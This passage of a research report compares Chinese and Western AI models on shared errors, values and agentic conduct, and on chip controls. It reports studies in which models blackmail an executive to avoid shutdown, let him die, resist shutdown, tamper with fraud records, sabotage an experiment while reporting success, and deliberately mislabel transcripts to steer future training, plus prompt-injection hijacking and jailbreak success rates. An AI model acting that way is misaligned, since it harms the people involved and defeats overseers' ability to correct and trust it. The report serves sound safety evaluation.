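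gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several attempts to reproduce the finding. None worked, even with instructions that described the employer as promoting Falun Gong. But about 85% of R1's programs counted as flawed before any political detail was added, so there was little room for an increase. CrowdStrike had also left out details of its method, and the people attempting the replication had no security background. The failure is a reason to doubt the result, but it doesn't refute it.

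Regardless of this dispute, R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong show that a restriction can affect technical work when the request contains a restricted name. Restrictions can also affect answers about health policy. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that, when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek supported suppressing protests by parents and justified limits on press coverage. But the question involved a protest in China as well as public health, so this is poor evidence that political training has changed the model's medical advice in general.

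## Do Chinese and Western models make the same mistakes?

Different companies' models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. In the few direct comparisons, a Chinese and a Western model are usually about as alike as any other pair. But none of the main studies measures the effect of a model's country of origin while controlling for its accuracy. This is a serious gap because more accurate models share more of their mistakes, regardless of who made the models.

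### Measuring shared mistakes

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. Some of these matches are luck. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that pick among them at random will match one time in three. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, the corrected value is

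(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. If two models agree on 60% of their shared errors, the value is (0.6 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.4.

This figure doesn't show how often the models fail on the same questions in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that covers both. It uses the same formula, but *a* is now the share of all questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. For models with accuracies *p* and *q* on four-option questions, the chance level is

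*c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/3.

Suppose two models each score 80%. Both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. Then *a* is 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76, *c* is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.31. An older measure, error consistency, treats any two wrong answers as agreement and gives 0.375 for the same pair. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

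### Accuracy matters more than the developer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the two results are similar, at 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

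In a third test, 20 models scored how well the résumé fitted the job in 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves, counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as its error, and correlated the errors across models. They then used regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair of models affected how similar the two models' errors were.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés (correlation) |
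|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02, could be chance |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, making both models more accurate raised agreement about six times as much as sharing a developer did. Models of similar size also agreed more, at least on Hugging Face, where sizes were known. The effect of architecture is hard to interpret because many of the 349 models are retrained versions of the same Qwen or Llama weights.

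The résumé correlations are probably too high. Both models' remainders contain the same human rating, so any error in that rating makes the models look more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but it calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Neither the résumé test nor Spiro's study included a Chinese model.

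The Helm data included 12 Chinese models: eight versions of Qwen, three of 01.AI's Yi and one from DeepSeek. Of the 2,485 pairs of models, 708 match a Chinese model with a non-Chinese one, but the regression has no term for country. On Hugging Face, a model's country is often unclear. For example, Smaug-Qwen2-72B comes from the American company Abacus AI but is built on Qwen2.

Among models from different companies, the closest match Kim and colleagues found was between two American ones, Writer's Palmyra X v3 and Google's text-unicorn. These models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public explanation.

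Goel and colleagues found the same effect of accuracy with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Models in more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They assumed that model *j* gets item *i* right with probability

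Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and looked for any remaining correlation. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

However, each item in this analysis is a single answer option, not a whole question. If nearly every model chooses the same false option, the method treats that option as very difficult to reject, and the shared mistake no longer counts as excess agreement. This is reasonable for testing whether two models are more alike than models in general, but someone who wants a second opinion will still get the same wrong answer from both.

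The estimates of difficulty also depend on which models are tested. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated questions those models tended to get wrong as hard in general. The correlation appeared when other companies' models were added. A fair comparison of Chinese and Western models would need plenty of both. On the Hugging Face data, a more flexible analysis sorted the models into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than any specialism, so at least some shared error is linked to lineage.

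### Favouritism in AI judges

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. They asked 39 models the same 8,707 questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

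The scores a judge gave other models correlated with their similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Judges from Meta, Google and Mistral showed the same bias as those from Alibaba.

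Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also can't give a stronger model credit for correctly answering questions that the judge gets wrong. A company that chooses a foreign judge to avoid favouritism will therefore benefit only if the judge makes different mistakes from the models it grades.

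### When every model is wrong

Some systems put a question to several models and take a vote, or use a router to pick the model most likely to answer correctly. If every model gets the same questions wrong, and these make up a share *β* of the total, any method that selects one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − *β*. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this ceiling with 67 models from 21 providers, including DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.7.

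*β* can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of failure.

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both patterns, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the ceiling is 75% in pattern 1 and 100% in pattern 2. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good result, since a majority vote would score 75% in pattern 1 and only 25% in pattern 2.

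All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so *β*, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2%. Picking the best model for each problem would therefore score 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a *β* of only 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate rests on few problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

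Multiple-choice tests can hide these joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Of 79 such questions asked without the answer options, 10 were missed by every model. The leaderboard studies used multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often models fail together on open-ended work.

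Getting close to the ceiling is also hard. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best of the trained routers captured only 9% of the possible improvement, and that gain could have been chance. A majority vote among three models was usually less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. Adding a Chinese model to two Western ones could therefore help, provided it is about as accurate and fails on different questions.

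*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, reports a similar result. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Pairs that cross the border

Chen doesn't separate Chinese from Western models, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. The pool of 15 models has four Chinese members, each from a different company, so 44 of its 96 pairs from different companies are cross-border. On a mix of standard tests, failures had an average correlation of 0.459 in those 96 pairs and 0.528 in pairs from the same company. Suppose the 52 pairs from different companies that don't cross the border were as alike as pairs from the same company. The average for cross-border pairs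 would then be

(96 × 0.459 − 52 × 0.528) / 44 ≈ 0.38.

The true figure is probably higher, since models from different companies tend to be less alike than models from the same one. The same calculation gives 0.35 on a harder test. These correlations include the effect of question difficulty. With a correlation of 0.38, two models that each fail on 5% of tasks would fail together about eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

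*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ran a small experiment to test whether an auditor from a different model family would share fewer errors with the main judge. Google's Gemma and a 27-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Replacing the judge helped more when the new system made different errors, whatever its family. The replacement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's improved results by 10 points, and the one whose errors overlapped most improved them by 3.

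Studies of model families in general give mixed results. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that read images, models' results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using judge models from different families did not reliably make their errors more varied. It also found that two judges trained from the same Qwen model, differing only in random seed, had errors with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

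The clearest sign of a national difference comes from Chinese internet slang. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked six models to match slang terms with English expressions. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely than the Western models to mistakenly choose a literal translation, as was GLM-5.2 when the instructions were in English. The Chinese models may have had trouble with Chinese slang because the answers were in English. With only three models on each side, the pattern may not hold more widely, but it suggests that using a Chinese and a Western model together could help with translation.

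### Answers with no right or wrong

Models also give similar answers when many different ones would be acceptable. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and compared them. The average similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing the same phone case.

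Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. For example, two quite different descriptions of a phone case will both mention phones. They still found some excess similarity in a stricter comparison, but left open whether the hivemind is real. This is a weaker objection to the comparison of DeepSeek with GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, because all three models answered the same requests.

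*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem by asking for single words. It gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas only 31% of people in an older American survey named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared.

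Each model's score is the average of −log₂ *s*, where *s* is the share of the other models' answers that match its own. A model scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match its own, and 2 bits if a quarter do. The 53 models from leading US laboratories averaged 1.54 bits, and the 27 Chinese models averaged 1.59.

If the Chinese models had a consensus of their own, they would score much higher, because they are outnumbered. Suppose every Chinese model output "pine" and every other model output "oak". Each Chinese model would match 26 of the other 104 models and score 2 bits, while each non-Chinese model would score about 0.4.

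Two models from the same company can differ far more than the national averages do. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that share a base model scored 1.61 and 3.23, though about two thirds of that difference disappeared when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer. All the requests were in English, and requests in Chinese might produce a wider national gap.

Post-training seems to strengthen models' preference for the most popular answers. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% after training on example conversations. The base model had already ranked many of these answers highly, so the examples mostly reinforced a preference from pretraining.

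### How to isolate the effect of country

Researchers could start by adding a country term to Kim and colleagues' regression:

agreement = *b*₀ + *b*₁(same developer) + *b*₂(different countries) + effects of accuracy, size and release date.

Here *b*₂ compares cross-border pairs of models with pairs from different developers in the same country. A clearly negative value would mean that cross-border pairs share errors less often. Someone could run this analysis now on the public Helm data, but those data cover only three Chinese developers and no model released after 2024.

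Each Helm model also appears in 70 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent evidence. In a similar analysis, Chen found that ignoring such overlaps shrank the margin of error to about a third of its proper size. One remedy is to shuffle the country labels among developers many times and see how often chance produces an equally large *b*₂.

A new study would ideally use current models and open-ended questions in both English and Chinese. It should record where a model's weights came from separately from its developer's nationality. It should also analyse politically restricted topics separately, because counting refusals as errors would make the two groups look more different than they are on ordinary work.

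A company choosing a second model to check its main Western model's answers would find a simpler experiment more useful. It could give the main model's wrong answers to two other models of equal accuracy, one Chinese and one from a different Western company. If the Chinese model caught no more of the errors than the Western one, its origin would be no advantage for that job.

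## Do Chinese and Western models differ in values and conduct?

Chinese and American models give much the same answers to questionnaires about morality, and both groups answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Their conduct as agents varies far more, but it depends more on the developer than on the country. For example, DeepSeek's and Google's models both behave badly in several tests.

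### Answers to moral questionnaires

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce or euthanasia are, on a scale from 1 to 10.

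Each model took each survey 20 times in each of six conditions. The survey was in English or Chinese, and the instructions gave the model a Chinese persona, an American one or none. The human answers used for comparison came from 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the first survey, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the second.

They rescaled each set of answers to an average of zero and the same spread. If *x* is a model's list of answers and *y* a person's, their similarity is

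*x* · *y* / (|*x*| |*y*|),

which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite patterns. A model that rates everything two points higher than a person does still scores 1.

All 20 models were more similar to American respondents than to Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, the average gap in similarity was 0.30. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

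The language of the survey mattered more than the developer's country. On the World Values Survey, similarity rose by 0.042 when the language matched the respondents' nationality and by 0.038 when the persona did, but by only 0.008 when the developer's country did.

A few topics account for much of the models' tilt toward American answers. The models and the American respondents rated statements about care much higher than the Chinese respondents did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. Haslett and colleagues suggest that English training text, distillation and training for harmlessness may all contribute, but they didn't test these explanations.

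The World Values Survey result is more useful than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire result, because the questionnaire distinguishes poorly between the two nations. Its average Chinese answer was slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the 19 World Values Survey questions left out security and political regimes, for which Chinese answers were missing and on which Chinese developers have most reason to train their models. Five models, two of them Chinese, always refused to answer some of the 19 questions, so the main comparison on this survey excludes them.

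An earlier study found a larger difference. Xuelin Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while ChatGLM-2 and Baidu's Ernie expressed collectivist ones. Haslett and colleagues point out that the study's only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, whom it treated as a stand-in for Westerners. The study also covered only two models on each side, all now several generations old. Both results could be right if Chinese models have since become more like American ones, but the earlier evidence is too limited to show a trend.

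### Bribes, taxes and whistleblowing in Mandarin

A national difference might appear only when a question concerns the state. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable actions were in short dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved institutions, such as paying an official informally for a permit, evading tax or reporting an employer's wrongdoing. Others were purely personal, such as deceiving a friend.

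Powdthavee compared one Chinese model, DeepSeek, with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The measure was the probability that a Western model's rating is higher than DeepSeek's, minus the probability that it is lower.

| Dilemmas | Difference (positive means DeepSeek was stricter) |
|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 0.158 |
| Institutional, in English | 0.046, could be chance |
| Personal, in Mandarin | −0.057, could be chance |

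A value of 0.158 means that in a random pair of ratings, DeepSeek's would be the stricter about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Powdthavee attributes this to political moderation of Chinese-language answers, but a general respect for rules that appears mainly in Mandarin would also fit the pattern. The combined figure doesn't separate refusing to condone a bribe from refusing to condone civil disobedience, which are quite different attitudes.

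The result is also less certain than 600 DeepSeek ratings suggest, because they cover at most 30 dilemmas, and repeated ratings of one dilemma aren't independent. The comparison, which Powdthavee calls exploratory, suggests a modest difference in one model, in one language and on one kind of subject. That is closer to a topic-specific restriction than a general disposition.

Answering in Mandarin didn't make the models' moral judgments noticeably Chinese. Across all the models, answers in Danish and Mandarin were nearly identical, although Denmark and China were the furthest apart of the nine language communities on measures of corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

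### Blackmail and a cancelled rescue

Survey answers poorly predict what a model does with real tools. The models that Haslett and colleagues surveyed rated care above every other moral concern, but three of them, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used blackmail in at least 80% of runs when researchers put them in charge of a simulated company's email.

That test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models. The model reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Willison quotes the study's finding that models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases. At that point there was no sign that Chinese models were worse.

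By 2026 the results had diverged. *From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, reports on the same test with 22 models from nine developers, and on two other tests. In one, the model can leak confidential documents. In the other, the executive is trapped in an overheating server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Each condition had 100 runs, and GPT-4o classified the roughly 7,000 responses.

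| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Let him die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 28% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 18% | 16% |

This comparison uses the newest large model from each of the five developers in the first six rows. The two Chinese models blackmailed in 85% of runs on average and the three American ones in 32%, a gap of 53 points. But the American models alone range from 0% to 95%. In the rescue scenario, the Chinese and American averages differ by only 19 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, both Chinese, differ by 87. Knowing that a model is Chinese therefore helps little in predicting whether it would cancel the call.

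Claude and GPT may behave worse in real use than their low scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, which may have improved its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. If newer models are similar, test awareness explains only a small part of the gap with DeepSeek. The scenarios had also been public since 2025, so any developer could have trained its models to handle similar ones.

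### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

New scenarios reduce the second problem. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built several for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and ran each one 20 times per model. Another model played the people involved, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts.

In the first, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The managers have decided to go ahead, and the agent can comply, refuse or interfere. In the second, a founder who is closing a start-up wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The judge counted the runs in which the agent changed company records to conceal evidence. In the third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the agent can send confidential material to outsiders.

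| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked material |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The Chinese models are in the middle of the range on interference and leaks. Most of the agents that interfered told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs, for instance by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi was the only other model to hide anything, when it once made an unauthorised backup without mentioning it.

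Record tampering is the best candidate for a national difference. The two Chinese models tampered in 37 of 40 runs (93%), compared with 82 of 220 (37%) for the 11 American models in this scenario. But models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so comparing developers is fairer. The average number of runs with tampering per model, out of 20, was 20 for DeepSeek, 19 for xAI, 17 for Moonshot, 15 for OpenAI, about 6 for Google and about 3 for Anthropic. Of the 15 possible pairs of these developers, 2 (13%) have a combined average at least as high as DeepSeek and Moonshot's, counting that pair itself. Chance could easily produce such a result, and most of the gap comes from Anthropic's and Google's low rates.

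The comparison also shows that results on one test do little to predict results on another. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 tampered equally often, but in the earlier test GPT-5.4 blackmailed in 1% of runs and Kimi in 71%.

In the fourth experiment, Claude models differed sharply from all the others. A model had to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told it that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of 90 attempts each. Kimi K2.6 did so in 14.4%, DeepSeek V4 in 12.2%, GPT-5.5 in 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the "compliant" label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, which shows that the label's consequence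 was influencing its answer.

On this task, DeepSeek and Kimi resembled GPT far more than GPT resembled Claude. Lynch and colleagues caution that they chose transcripts about matters Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, so other models might falsify labels on other subjects.

The researchers also warn against ranking models by any of these rates. With only 20 runs, the margins of error are wide (17 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 64% to 95%). They also refined their scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so a low rate for Kimi or DeepSeek could mean only that nobody searched for the version of the scenario that would produce a higher one.

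### Shutdown, flattery and honesty

Tests of shutdown resistance also show wide differences among American models. In an experiment discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), models worked through a series of questions and then learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. A gap between a Chinese and an American model could not be much larger than this 72-point gap between two American ones.

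The main comparison of sycophancy comes from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays users and colleagues and another scores the conversation. In a 2025 pilot with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found sycophancy scores from about 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.038 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 3, an older Claude model. Kimi K2, which was also tested, scored no higher than Claude Opus 3. For problematic behaviour in general, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* lists Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 among the models with worrying results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the best performers.

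A larger audit, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), used 181 scenarios and gave each model 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by acting without being asked and then misdescribing what it had done. Anthropic has an interest in a test on which Claude comes first, although judges from Google and OpenAI also scored the transcripts. Anthropic has since handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that other developers will see its results as neutral.

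Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that monitors models from 15 developers around the world, has found a similar divide. In its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on tests of safeguards, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Google's and xAI's models, like the Chinese ones, did not consistently score that high. On MASK, which tests models' honesty, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

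None of these audits compares Chinese and Western models on reward hacking, the kind of cheating on tests that a small Qwen model learned from OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported larger gaps between Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. In its hijacking tests, an attacker hid instructions in material that an agent read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow these instructions. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

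These differences are big, but they reflect how well a model resists attack rather than how it tends to behave when nobody is attacking it. A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. Automated attacks tailored to the model took longer to succeed than against other open-weight models, but less time than against closed American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates its developer, Z.ai, as more transparent than its Chinese peers and notes some safety research built into its products.

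GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but it never refused to develop an attack when the task contained no obvious sign of malice. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the models under different conditions in its biology comparison. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including their developers' external filters, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own computers, without any filter that Z.ai might use. This is a fair way to estimate what a criminal could get from each product, but it can't show that the underlying models differ in their willingness to help.

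CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. This time the American models' outer filters were off, but the evaluation measured hacking skill, not whether K3 would deceive or sabotage its user.

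The US government also has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The same model can also produce different results depending on how it is run. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 twice, once through Moonshot's service with reasoning and a filter on, and once from the published weights with neither. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers single scores too unstable to guide policy.

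### Tendency, safety training or ability?

Lower ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's conduct. Blackmail takes some planning, so a weak model may score well only because it can't carry it out. Qwen2.5-7B never blackmailed anyone, but it leaked documents, which is easier, in 49% of runs. DeepSeek's blackmail rate, however, rose from 72% to 99% over four increasingly capable models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, blackmailed almost as often.

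Ability may matter more in the fraud scenario. Lynch and colleagues found that models usually helped the founder because they hadn't recognised the harm. DeepSeek V4's 20 out of 20 could therefore reflect poor judgement about what the payment meant rather than a willingness to conceal fraud. To check this, researchers could ask each model afterwards whether the records suggested fraud, and compare only the runs in which it recognised that they did.

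Safety training explains much of the rest. The blackmail rate fell from 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to zero for Opus 4.6, and from 91% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 1% for GPT-5.4. Country of origin can't explain these declines, because each occurred within a single American company. Adding an instruction not to jeopardise human safety also had very different effects on different models.

| Model and behaviour | Without the safety line | With it |
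|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, blackmail | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, letting the executive die | 91% | 10–13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, blackmail | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, blackmail | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 91% | 9% |

Under the standard set at the start, a disposition has to hold across situations and survive changes in wording. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 comes closest to meeting this standard. It harmed people or leaked secrets in at least 94% of runs in each of the three scenarios, and the safety line barely reduced its blackmail. This looks like a real readiness to put its own survival or goals first, at least in simulations, and no rule about Chinese politics explains it. Claude's false labels also look like a disposition, because they appeared in five models and varied with what the label would be used for.

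A tendency counts as a difference between Chinese and Western models only if it is common among Chinese developers and rarer among Western ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro shares DeepSeek's readiness to let a man die, while Kimi K2.6 does not. Both Chinese models tested for record tampering did it often, but Grok and GPT-5.4 did it just as often. No finding on values or conduct outside politics yet meets this standard, though the evidence on conduct comes mostly from two Chinese developers. The current flagships from Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax have had far less scrutiny of this kind, so a shared tendency could still turn up.

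## Will the US–China split make the models more independent?

The split will probably make Chinese models gradually less dependent on Western ones, mainly by making distillation harder. Chip controls alone could have the opposite effect, because a lab that is short of computing power has more to gain from copying Western models. Even after a complete break, both groups of models would train on much the same web pages and compete to do the same kinds of work.

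### Chips

Chinese laboratories have avoided US export controls partly by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units,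 so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so the rule could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

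The export controls have gaps. In January the US began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes the conditions). Florian Brand told Lambert in July that he thought chip smuggling had increased substantially.

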